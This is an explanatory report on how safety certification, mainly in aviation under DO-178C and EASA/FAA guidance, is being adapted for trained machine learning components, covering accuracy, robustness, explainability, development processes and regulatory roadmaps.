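# Safety certification of machine learning components: accuracy, robustness and explainability

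## What safety certification requires and where machine learning does not fit

Safety certification is the procedure by which a public authority, or an organisation acting for one, confirms that a product is safe enough to enter service. The developer must produce the evidence, and the authority examines it. A machine learning component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image or one that marks suspected tumours on a scan. Certification practice grew up around mechanical parts, electronics and hand-written software. It fits trained components badly because it relies on engineers being able to write down what each part should do and then show that it does that and nothing more.

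The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. That level differs between an airliner and the same aircraft in military use.

### Who approves what

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve each civil aircraft design before it flies. Car makers in the EU need approval from a national authority before they sell a model, while those in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews most medical devices above the lowest risk class. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies do most of that work.

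The legal requirement is usually short. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, summarises the European aircraft rules in one sentence: systems should safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. The detail is in industry standards that the authority recognises as an acceptable means of compliance, a method of showing that the product meets the rule. For airborne software that standard is DO-178C, published by RTCA in the United States and by EUROCAE in Europe as ED-12C. A developer may propose another method, but then has to persuade the authority that it works.

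### From hazard to evidence

Aviation has the most explicit process for determining what evidence a developer must provide for a given hazard. Engineers first list the ways an aircraft function could fail, then grade each failure by its worst effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large aeroplanes, defines the grades and the terms for how rare failures of each grade must be. In practice, each term corresponds to an average probability per flight hour, and each grade to an assurance level.

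| Severity | Effect | Tolerable frequency | Per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload, possibly injuries | Remote: may happen several times across a number of aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote: may happen a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁷ | B |
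| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ | A |

Minor failures carry level D, and failures with no effect on safety carry level E. The strictest limit is one in a billion hours for each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this comes from dividing the overall goal of less than one accident in ten million hours by the number of such conditions, assuming a large aircraft has about a hundred. The FAA's fail-safe principle also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

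*AFE 87* (2020), a report by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) with members from Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the FAA and others, describes how levels are assigned within a design. A function receives a level based on its worst hazard, and designers add backups or monitors. Each piece of software or hardware then receives its own level, derived from the function's. That level determines how much evidence the developer must produce.

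Other industries use similar grades. In ISO 26262, the standard for cars, they run from ASIL A to ASIL D (automotive safety integrity level), depending on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. In IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, they run from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The National Academies give traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of SIL 4.

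### Why software has no failure rate

Hydraulic pumps wear out, and records of many pumps yield a failure rate. A coding mistake is present from the day someone writes it, and it produces the same wrong result in every aircraft whenever the triggering input arrives. The FAA distinguishes a failure, an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, from an error, which may be a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. An error can cause a failure but does not count as one.

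Testing alone cannot establish the failure rate required at the most critical level. To show fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one test rig. AVSI, citing a 1993 analysis by Butler and Finelli, also concludes that testing alone cannot in practice give the confidence a life-critical system needs.

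The standards therefore prescribe development assurance, which the FAA defines as planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected their errors. In outline, a developer following DO-178C writes high-level requirements for the software, refines them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and writes the code. The developer also traces every requirement to code and every piece of code back to a requirement. The developer then tests against the requirements and measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure those tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

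According to AVSI, the safety assessment treats software purely qualitatively and assumes that the disciplined process has kept design errors from contributing to the hazard. AVSI considers this assumption arguably justified for conventional software because the techniques have proved very effective. The assumption is important because redundancy does not protect against design errors. Designers commonly run copies of the same program on several independent computers, which protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program, since every copy contains it.

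### How a supervised model comes about

Current certification work on machine learning concentrates on supervised learning, in which the developer collects examples that pair an input with the correct answer, or label. For example, an image might be paired with the word "pedestrian". *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from French industry and research institutes, formally describes training as using pairs of inputs *x* and answers *u* to search for a function *h*, with adjustable parameters θ, that comes as close as possible to the unknown target function. The model is called a classifier if the answers are categories and a regressor if they are continuous quantities.

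In a neural network the parameters are mostly weights. The network consists of layers of small computing units called nodes. A node multiplies each incoming value *a* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and applies a simple non-linear function φ:

output = φ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training starts with weights that give poor answers. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the labels, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and these steps repeat many times. For the components considered here, the developer then freezes the weights, so the model does not learn in service.

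Developers divide the examples into three sets. They adjust the weights on the training set, compare candidate models and settings on the validation set, and keep the test set aside to judge the final model on inputs that played no part in building it. ("Validation" in systems engineering means something else: checking that the requirements are the right ones.)

Even a well-run process leaves a gap between the model and the target function. Delseny and colleagues trace this gap to three sources: the chosen family of functions may not contain the target, the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs, and the optimisation may stop short of the best function it could have found. A test set gives the proportion of correct answers on another sample, from which the developer has to infer how the model will perform on untested inputs. DO-178C does not provide for this kind of statistical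 evidence. The failure rate of an aircraft function also does not translate directly into a tolerable error rate for one model inside it.

### Where the conventional evidence fails

Requirements are the first difficulty, because nobody has managed to write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. That is a large part of the reason for using machine learning. The training examples serve as the specification instead, and AVSI judged them inadequate for this because a training set may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the component will receive. If the dataset is the specification, there is also no independent standard for judging whether the dataset is wrong, so some requirements must exist outside the data.

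Tracing also fails for trained networks. In conventional code, an engineer can point to the line that implements a requirement. A trained network's behaviour is spread over thousands or millions of weights, and printing them all does not reveal what any of them is for. The backward trace is affected most, because its purpose is to show that the software contains no unintended function.

Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but the result is no longer meaningful. Conventional code branches, so a test that takes one path leaves others unexercised, and the coverage measurement reveals them. A typical network applies the same multiplications and additions to every input, so a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who write from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine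 Learning Certification*. A finer measure, such as requiring a test for each combination of active ReLU nodes, does not obviously help, because a network of 300 such nodes, tiny by current standards, has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number.

The worst mismatches do not arise at level D, because DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing of code to low-level requirements at that level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) reviews the existing standards for level D and argues that learned components can be certified there without new regulations. The argument does not apply to levels A to C.

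### Accuracy, robustness and explainability

If tracing and coverage no longer give confidence, something else has to. Most proposals turn on three properties of the trained model.

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, a component's outputs match the correct ones over its operational domain, which is the written description of the conditions it is meant to work in. The definition includes the domain because a model that scores 99 per cent on daylight images may do far worse at night.

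Robustness is the property of keeping acceptable outputs when inputs change slightly, contain noise or are abnormal. For small changes it has a precise form. A regressor *f* is locally robust at an input *x* if

|*f*(*x* + Δ) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ for every change Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the size of disturbance to withstand and δ the largest acceptable shift in the output. For a classifier, the output must stay the same: *f*(*x* + Δ) = *f*(*x*). Global robustness means that the condition holds at every input in the domain.

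A regressor can have global robustness, and AVSI calls training one relatively trivial because it amounts to limiting how sharply the output changes with the input. Too much robustness is harmful, since a regressor can be perfectly robust by never responding to its input. A classifier cannot be robust at every point of a continuous input space unless it always gives the same answer, because a tiny disturbance will flip its answer for an input right at the boundary between, for example, "runway" and "no runway". Evidence for classifiers therefore concerns neighbourhoods around chosen examples, and a result for one set of examples may not hold for a slightly different set.

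Explainability is the extent to which people can get understandable and correct information about how the component produces its outputs. EASA's definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, adds that the information must be relevant, suitably detailed and timely. A pilot needs a short explanation within seconds, whereas an engineer or accident investigator needs much more detail and can wait for it. Correctness matters because a plausible explanation can still misdescribe the computation.

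A component can be accurate, robust or explainable without having either of the other two properties. Consider a component that reads air temperature and humidity and warns the crew of ice on the wings. A large network might answer correctly for 99 per cent of the readings that occur in service, but with its wrong answers scattered so finely among the right ones that a change of a tenth of a degree can flip almost any answer. This network is accurate but not robust, and nobody can explain what its weights do. A similar network could be trained on records from an aircraft whose wings ice up in quite different conditions, with a limit on how sharply it can respond. Its answers would hold steady around nearly every reading but often be wrong, so it would be robust but inaccurate, and just as opaque. A rule that warns whenever the tenths digit of the temperature is odd is easy to explain, but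 it is no more accurate than a coin toss and its answer changes with every tenth of a degree.

### The gaps that the aviation industry listed

Two documents set out the mismatch between the standards and machine learning for aviation as a whole. The earlier is AFE 87. Its team reviewed more than 150 papers and found little research on safety assurance in an otherwise large literature. AVSI listed eight problems:

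1. DO-178C and its hardware counterpart DO-254 contain no guidance for learning algorithms, and developers may be unable to meet some of their objectives.
2. A model that keeps adapting may not repeat its behaviour, and claims of repeatability may not earn trust even for a fixed model whose internal states nobody fully understands.
3. Routine, unusual and emergency conditions are endless, so developers may have to confine the component to what its training and verification covered.
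4. Recorded data must truly represent the system over its whole range of operation, and a simulator that supplies data needs qualification of its own.
5. Snow, fog, icing, a scratched lens or an ageing sensor can degrade the inputs.
6. Tracing and coverage analysis cannot show that a model has no unintended function.
7. Slight changes to an input can produce wrong outputs, and existing tools find such inputs more readily than they prove that none exist.
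8. A model usually has some error rate even on its test data, so designers must assume that it will be wrong from time to time.

Repeatability is the least serious concern for frozen models. Training involves chance, but a frozen network performs fixed arithmetic, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its outputs as neither random nor unpredictable. The other seven concerns apply fully to frozen models. AVSI concluded that existing guidance still applies to the software and hardware that run a model but is not enough for the model itself.

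The later document came from a joint committee of EUROCAE (working group WG-114) and the American standards body SAE International (committee G-34). By early 2021 the committee had more than 500 members, including regulators. The two bodies published the document separately in 2021, SAE International as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988) and EUROCAE as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022). It compares the software, hardware and system standards with the way developers build learned components, both for aircraft and for ground systems such as air traffic control. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reported its conclusion that the existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means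 of compliance.

*EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a conference talk by leaders of the committee, grouped the difficulties under specification, representative data, robustness and verification, and explainability. Explainability is more prominent there than in AVSI's eight problems, which cover it only indirectly, as the difficulty of understanding what happens inside a network. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* anticipated no change to the European regulation for models trained before deployment. The supporting standard did not yet exist, however, and the committee's roadmap scheduled a first issue, covering models trained offline, for 2022.

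## What the research agendas and roadmaps recommended

AVSI and the joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE listed what the existing standards lack. Other groups worked on how to fill the gaps. EASA and a Swiss start-up designed a development process for neural networks, and a group of French engineers and researchers drew up the properties that a certifiable model should have. In 2025, two American groups set out the research they considered still missing. EASA, the FAA and the German standards bodies also published roadmaps, which deal more with how to produce rules and standards than with how to build a component.

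### A development process for learned components

One of EASA's first technical projects on machine learning was a partnership with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops flight software using neural networks. In March 2020, EASA published the project's report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN)*, which used a visual landing aid as its worked example. The worked example in a second project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021, was a camera system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) presents the second project and summarises the first.

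Their main recommendation is a W-shaped process. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests going up the right. The W adds another V for data and training:

1. Engineers derive the component's requirements from those of the system.
2. They collect, label and process the training, validation and test data to match the requirements.
3. Before training, they choose the metrics, the candidate architectures, the way of selecting among them, and the training hardware and software.
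4. They train and compare models until they have the best one.
5. They evaluate that single model on the test set, estimate how well it will handle new inputs, and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment.
6. They convert the model to run on the target computer, which usually differs from the development machine.
7. They check accuracy, execution time and memory use on the target computer.
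8. They verify independently that the team used the data correctly and that the data meet the requirements.
9. They verify the whole subsystem against its requirements.

Cima and colleagues call the wording of the fifth step in the 2020 report somewhat misleading because it blurred the usual separation of the test set from model training and comparison. If a developer tries twenty models on the test set and keeps the one that scores highest, the choice will partly reflect luck, so the score will overstate how good the model is.

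Even a properly measured score applies only to inputs that resemble the ones the developers planned for. Cima and colleagues therefore treated detecting out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the training and test data, as a precondition for any performance guarantee. They also surveyed explanation techniques and asked which gaps these could fill in learning assurance, the planned activities a developer uses to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process.

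Daedalean had a commercial interest in the result, since it was building the sort of product that EASA could approve under such a process. The report disclaims any commitment about future approvals. Cima and colleagues note that the French group reached compatible findings a year later, but the two efforts were not fully independent, because Guillaume Soudain of EASA co-wrote the CoDANN II report and reviewed the French white paper.

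### Process or properties

Delseny and colleagues wrote that white paper for DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French and Canadian research programme. Their working group included engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway company SNCF. According to *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (Pagetti, 2022), the group started in April 2019 and held 48 sessions in which certification and machine learning specialists taught each other their fields.

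The group first tried to trace each choice a developer makes, such as how to set the initial weights, to its effect on the safety of the system. Training proved too opaque for that, so the group instead chose eight intermediate properties that would make certification easier: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability.

It also discussed precedents in technology that authorities already accept. A Kalman filter, which estimates an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, depends on data and statistical assumptions much as a learned model does. Confidence in the filter comes from a standard with detailed tests for that one function, so copying this approach would require a new standard for every learned function. Complex processors are also partly black boxes, but engineers can point to years of widespread use, which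 a component trained for one task doesn't have.

A third approach was to start from models that are easy to certify and find out what they can do. A decision tree is explainable because anyone can read off the decisions that led to an output. For some small neural networks, software can prove that a property holds for every input. One such tool, Reluplex, had handled networks with eight layers and 300 nodes.

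From these analyses the group derived seven challenges, each with a list of open questions.

| Challenge | What it involves | One of the open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | Relating a model's error rate to the safety of the system | How does performance on a dataset translate into performance in operation? |
| Resilience | Keeping the system working after a fault or error | How can a developer assess whether two models are dissimilar? |
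| Specifiability | Describing the system correctly and completely in requirements | How can a developer find behaviour that training added? |
| Data quality and representativeness | Having sound data that cover the operational domain | How can a developer quantify the representativeness of images or text? |
| Explainability | Making the model's behaviour understandable | How much explanation does certification need? |
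| Robustness | Coping with abnormal inputs and treating similar inputs alike | How can a developer measure the similarity of two images? |
| Verifiability | Checking that the model meets its requirements | When can testing stop? |

Delseny and colleagues distinguish two ways of using such properties. In process-based certification, which most current standards use, the developer completes a prescribed development process, and the authority accepts this as assurance that the product meets the rules. In property-based certification, the developer shows that the product has a prescribed set of properties. The FAA had explored this approach since 2016 under the name Overarching Properties and had reduced the set to three. Intent means that the defined functions are correct and complete for the desired behaviour. Correctness means that the implementation performs those functions under foreseeable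 conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Both approaches are hard to apply to machine learning. Trust in the process is justified for conventional software by its track record, but learned components have little of one. Trust in properties requires a complete list of them and a way to measure each one. Delseny and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on the list, and their own changed. Pagetti's presentation a year later gives eleven properties, adding repeatability, provability and monitorability.

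The white paper suggests combining verification of the final model with evidence about how it was developed. If a formal proof fully covers the main requirements, the authority might ask for less evidence about the intermediate steps. If the final verification is weak, the developer has to show more about how it built the model. This is the paper's most useful idea for a standard, because it lets small networks that can be formally verified and large ones that can't follow the same rules with different evidence.

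### Guidance first or applications first

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) set out three phases of European work. EASA would first develop guidelines, then turn them into regulations and acceptable means of compliance, and later adapt these as the technology moved towards full autonomy. The roadmap grouped applications by how much human involvement they require, from assistance to autonomous operation. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) drew on experience with real use cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise EASA's framework as having three technical parts: assurance of the AI itself, human factors, and mitigation of the remaining safety risks.

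The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* followed in 2024. According to AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024), the FAA consulted industry and other regulators, including EASA. Bezzecchi and colleagues list its seven principles:

1. Work within the existing aviation safety system, and add new methods only where the current ones clearly fall short.
2. Focus on assuring safety and, where possible, improving it.
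3. Avoid treating AI as a person. Responsibility stays with the designers and developers.
4. Distinguish learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service.
5. Proceed in small steps, starting with narrow functions of low criticality.
6. Use the safety continuum, gaining experience in lower-risk settings such as experimental aircraft and drones.
7. Rely on standards that industry develops by consensus.

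The FAA (2024) also listed five areas of work, including research, training its own staff and using AI to improve safety. The fourth principle, which distinguishes fixed models from changing ones, has the clearest technical consequence, because an authority can examine a fixed model once, but approval of a changing model would also have to cover its future versions. The other principles guide the regulator's choices but do not specify what evidence a developer should collect.

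Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach as standards first and the American one as applications first. EASA wanted usable guidance before it approved the first applications. The FAA preferred to learn from individual projects, agree on evidence for each, and standardise later. Early guidance tells developers what to expect, but the regulator has to write it with little experience of real approvals. Working through individual projects provides that experience, though an agreement about one simple function may not apply to the next. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for companies that would have to satisfy both authorities, warn that the difference could force applicants to do certification work twice.

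EASA and the FAA differ in approach, but the difference is easy to overstate. EASA based its guidance partly on Daedalean's landing and traffic systems, and the FAA, in its seventh principle, commits to the same kind of consensus standard that EASA needs.

Germany's roadmap, which the standards bodies DIN and DKE prepared for the federal government, covers the whole economy. Some 300 experts produced DIN and DKE's *Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The first of its five main recommendations, as listed in DIN's *Recommendations for action of the Standardization Roadmap AI*, was to introduce data reference models so that AI systems can work together. More than 570 experts contributed to the second edition, DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). DKE counts 116 needs for standards in it, under nine topics that include mobility,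 medicine, and testing and certification. The roadmap was to provide the basis for a globally recognised seal of approval, according to CEN-CENELEC's *DIN and DKE published the second edition of the German Standardization Roadmap*. Committees can use such an inventory to see where standards are missing, but they still have to work out what each standard should require.

### Better components or better systems around them

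The National Academies argued for working on whole systems. Their committee considered physical systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, using the technology available at the end of 2024. It compared the 97.0 per cent accuracy of a leading image classifier with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which it gives as a common baseline for safety-critical systems, and concluded that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

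The two figures are not directly comparable, because image classifiers make errors per image and safety targets usually count failures per hour. Delseny and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. A car in a city might have to recognise one obstacle a minute, so a model that misses one in a thousand fails 0.06 times an hour. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, it fails 0.001 times an hour. The National Academies' conclusion still holds after this conversion. At 97 per cent accuracy and only one object an hour, the classifier makes 0.03 errors an hour, which is 30 million times the limit if every error is dangerous.

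Safety engineers can respond by adding fault detection or other sensors, such as radar for when the camera fails. They can also use a component that outputs an uncertainty estimate for each input, so that the system relies on it only when it is likely to be right. Delseny and colleagues decide whether outside protection is necessary by comparing the model's uncertainty with the acceptable risk. If the uncertainty is well above the acceptable risk, the system needs an independent safeguard, however carefully the model is engineered. If the two are similar, the developer must control both the model's statistical errors and ordinary engineering mistakes. If the uncertainty is far lower, engineering mistakes dominate and the existing standards are enough.

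The National Academies' research agenda is less focused on systems than this argument would suggest. The first seven of its ten research gaps concern the component, its data or its training:

- tools for specifying and collecting data;
- benchmark datasets for safety-critical tasks;
- learning algorithms that cope with changing conditions;
- ways to prevent or detect reliance on non-causal patterns;
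- explanation methods that work at scale;
- ways to represent uncertainty about complex predictions;
- ways to calibrate that uncertainty, so that the stated probabilities match what happens.

The other three are verification of larger networks, evaluation of whole systems over their life, and metrics for particular tasks and scenarios.

The proposal for benchmarks is the most specific. Each dataset would divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Nobody knows exactly how often each scenario will occur, so the component would have to keep the risk tolerable over a range of possibilities. If *p*ₛ is the probability of scenario *s*, *h*ₛ the harm to expect from the component in it, and *r* the tolerable risk, the condition is

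Σₛ *p*ₛ*h*ₛ ≤ *r* for every set of probabilities under consideration

A car's vision component would then have to be safe enough in a snowy year as well as an average one. Delseny and colleagues had asked for something similar in training, because the usual loss functions do not distinguish errors by their effect on safety. Missing a pedestrian is far worse than braking for one who is not there.

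A US National Science Foundation workshop in February 2025 started from the design of learning algorithms. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports the discussions of about 80 participants, whose four groups covered defining safety, designing for it, analysing it, and attacks and defences. It recommends making safety a main objective of training alongside accuracy, and calls for specification languages that can express both absolute and statistical requirements and for closer work between machine learning and formal verification researchers. Most participants were academics, and the participant list includes no aviation regulator, aircraft maker or car maker. The workshop also covered chatbots and AI agents, so many of its proposals concern systems very different from the frozen components that aviation is trying to certify.

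### Where the recommendations agree and differ

The roadmaps mainly plan regulation and standardisation. The four documents that address the engineering directly compare as follows.

| | Cima and colleagues | Delseny and colleagues | National Academies | Alur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Build datasets from requirements and verify them independently | Treat the dataset as part of the specification | Develop tools for data requirements, and benchmarks that grade harm | Build realistic benchmarks that change over time |
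| Accuracy | Estimate performance on new inputs and recheck it on the target computer | Link errors on a dataset to failures in operation | Give calibrated uncertainty for each output | Quantify uncertainty rigorously |
| Robustness | Pass failure cases to the safety assessment | Define similarity between inputs, and prove robustness where possible | Verify larger networks and realistic changes such as weather | Go beyond small artificial changes to rain, fog and unfamiliar threats |
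| Explainability | Match techniques to gaps in learning assurance and to users' needs | Demonstrate it in depth where the safety case depends on it | Trace errors to input features or training examples | Combine it with robustness |
| Runtime monitoring | Detect out-of-distribution inputs | Check inputs, outputs and internal states | Detect novel inputs and departures from the operational domain | Check behaviour against formal requirements |
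| System design | Divide assurance levels between the network and other parts | Add independent safeguards when the model is too uncertain | Add sensors and fault detection, and evaluate the whole system | Use safe defaults and let people override the system |

All four groups consider a good average score on test data not enough, and all want some check on the component while it operates. The National Academies and Alur and colleagues also criticize robustness research because much of it proves that a network tolerates small changes to individual pixels, while fog and rain alter an image in ways that a mathematical limit on pixel changes does not describe.

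The recommendations differ most on explainability. Delseny and colleagues would let a model remain a black box if neither the safety assessment nor the component's specification requires an explanation. Participants in the American workshop considered a model unsafe if it gives correct answers for the wrong reasons. The National Academies take a more practical view, in which explanations help developers find false patterns in the data. For example, a network that learns to recognise aircraft by the blue sky around them may pass every test on clear-weather images but fail when an aircraft appears against a mountainside. An explanation could expose the problem, but so could a test set with more varied backgrounds, so the example does not settle whether certification should require explanations.

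### What a standard could use

The W-shaped process was the recommendation closest to a standard. It lists activities in order, and an auditor can check whether a developer kept the test set separate, recorded the training set-up and measured the model again on the target computer. The French proposal to treat the dataset as part of the specification is also usable because it applies familiar requirements for correctness, completeness and consistency to the data. Neither recommendation specifies how good the results have to be.

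The demand for a guarantee on new inputs shows how hard that is to specify. Delseny and colleagues examined a classical theorem that limits how far a model's error in operation can exceed its error on the training data. In simplified form, the gap δ shrinks as the number of examples *N* grows:

δ ≈ √(VC / *N*)

VC measures the complexity of the model. For a complexity of 10⁵, the paper's example for deep learning, a gap of 10⁻⁵ requires about 10¹⁵ examples, which would take about 32 million years to collect at one per second. The paper notes that newer theorems need fewer examples in some cases. In 2021, a standard could therefore require a bound but could not offer a generally practical way to obtain one. EASA's later MLEAP study took up this problem.

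Some of the recommended methods were ready only for simple outputs. A classifier can return a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent, and developers can calibrate its confidence with little data. A standard could specify both, provided that conditions in service match those of the calibration data. The National Academies found no general method of representing uncertainty about the future paths of several cars and cyclists, and calibration for such predictions was still ad hoc. Proofs of robustness worked on small networks, but the National Academies judged the methods to be orders of magnitude short of the scale of the perception models in use.

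Other recommendations only named research problems. No group offered an accepted measure of whether an image dataset represents its operational domain, or of when a developer has tested enough. Runtime monitoring had broad support but was also an open research problem. Delseny and colleagues described detecting out-of-distribution inputs as ongoing research without guaranteed reliability, and Alur and colleagues pointed out that a monitor in service usually has no correct answer to compare the output with. A standard could require developers to include a monitor, but these documents offered no general test of whether the monitor was good enough.

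## Aviation standards and rules for machine learning

Europe's rules for machine learning in aviation are still proposals, and the industry standard meant to support them is a draft. Developers can still apply for approval, and each agrees with the authority on the evidence its project needs. In Europe, that discussion starts from a series of EASA concept papers.

### Which documents count

The EU AI Act, the general European law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. Its Article 108 obliges EASA to bring the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules, which EASA is doing through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of rules that the agency intends to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling. The work starts with a general framework and generic means of compliance, followed by adaptations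 for each branch of aviation.

The concept papers have no legal force of their own. In Issue 2, EASA calls its objectives usable but not yet definitive guidance, but it can cite them in a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle a question specific to one project. In April 2022, after applicants had proposed systems containing neural networks, EASA went further with *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). This is a special condition, a requirement that the agency adds when its existing specifications do not cover a novel feature. It requires applicants under the small-aeroplane rules to meet every applicable objective in Issue 1 of the concept paper. EASA cited a fairly narrow gap in the existing specifications, which did not deal adequately with explainability or ethics.

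The FAA settles such questions through issue papers, which also apply to one case at a time. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its roadmap does not yet prescribe detailed certification rules, so an American applicant has less guidance to consult in advance.

| Document | Issued | Covers | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Machine learning that assists people or works with them | Guidance, binding where EASA cites it for a project |
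| Proposed rule NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | The same uses, across all of aviation | Proposal |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Adds advanced automation and more AI techniques | Draft guidance |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Not yet published | Frozen models from supervised learning, up to level C | Draft industry standard |

### EASA's AI levels

EASA grades applications by how much authority passes from a person to the system. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes Levels 0 to 3. *Navigating the Runway* and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 3, give the sublevels.

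| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Information automation | The system analyses data in the background, with no link to a decision |
| 1A | Human augmentation | The system improves what a person perceives, and the person decides |
| 1B | Decision assistance | The system helps a person choose, and the person decides |
| 2A | Cooperation | The system acts automatically to help a person reach the person's own goal |
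| 2B | Collaboration | Person and system pursue a shared goal, and the person can override the system |
| 3A | Supervised advanced automation | The system decides, and a remote person can step in when alerted |
| 3B | Unsupervised advanced automation | The system decides with no person involved |

The AI level is separate from the assurance level, which depends on how severe a failure would be. A display that shows the pilot the runway's position is Level 1, although a wrong position close to the ground could be dangerous. Cabin lighting that adjusts itself under the crew's oversight would be Level 2, but would have almost no effect on safety. EASA uses both levels to decide how much evidence is required.

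According to Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and places Level 3B around 2050. The Level 1 objectives therefore matter most for frozen components in the near term.

### The building blocks of trustworthiness

Issue 2 groups its objectives into four blocks. The first, trustworthiness analysis, comes before any development. The applicant describes the application and its AI level, then assesses its safety, information security and ethics. The second, AI assurance, covers the learning process, explanations for engineers and investigators, and data recording in service. The third, human factors, covers explanations for pilots and controllers, the interface, and the handling of errors. The fourth, safety risk mitigation, adds protection where the applicant cannot gain enough insight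 into the model.

Explainability had its own block in Issue 1. Issue 2 divides it by audience, treating explanations for engineers as evidence about the model and explanations for pilots as part of the interface.

The ethics assessment is the part least familiar to aviation engineers. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller lists EASA's topics for it, which include personal data, unfair bias, loss of skills and people's attachment to the system. Few of these matter for a component that finds runways. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 3 nevertheless requires every applicant to complete the first block in full, while the depth of the other three varies with the AI level and the criticality of the application.

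### The W-shaped process as EASA applies it

The CoDANN reports proposed the W-shaped process as a sequence of engineering activities. EASA adopted the sequence in Issue 1 of its concept paper and attached numbered objectives, which an applicant can be asked to meet one by one. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain the main ones in Issue 2, with the prefix DM for data management and LM for learning management. For a component that finds the runway in a camera image, the first five steps are:

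1. **Requirements.** The developer derives the component's requirements from the system's and defines its operational design domain: the distances, approach angles, light, weather and runway types it must handle.
2. **Data management.** The developer sets requirements for complete, accurate and correctly labelled images, checks the images against them (DM-07 and DM-08), and records where they came from.
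3. **Learning process management.** The developer chooses the performance metrics (LM-02) and identifies the hardware and software used for training (LM-03).
4. **Training and its verification.** The developer trains the model, tests it on independent images (LM-05), and puts a number on how far its performance on new images could fall short (LM-04).
5. **Implementation.** The developer converts the model for the aircraft's computer, documents each transformation, and shows that none has degraded the model's behaviour (LM-06).
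The remaining steps verify the converted model, the team's use of the data and the finished component, as in the CoDANN reports.

EASA does not need to trust the training software unless the developer wants credit for it, for example by arguing that the training reliably produces a safe model. In that case, the developer must qualify the training tools. EASA prefers developers to rely on these tools as little as possible and to concentrate the evidence on the frozen model.

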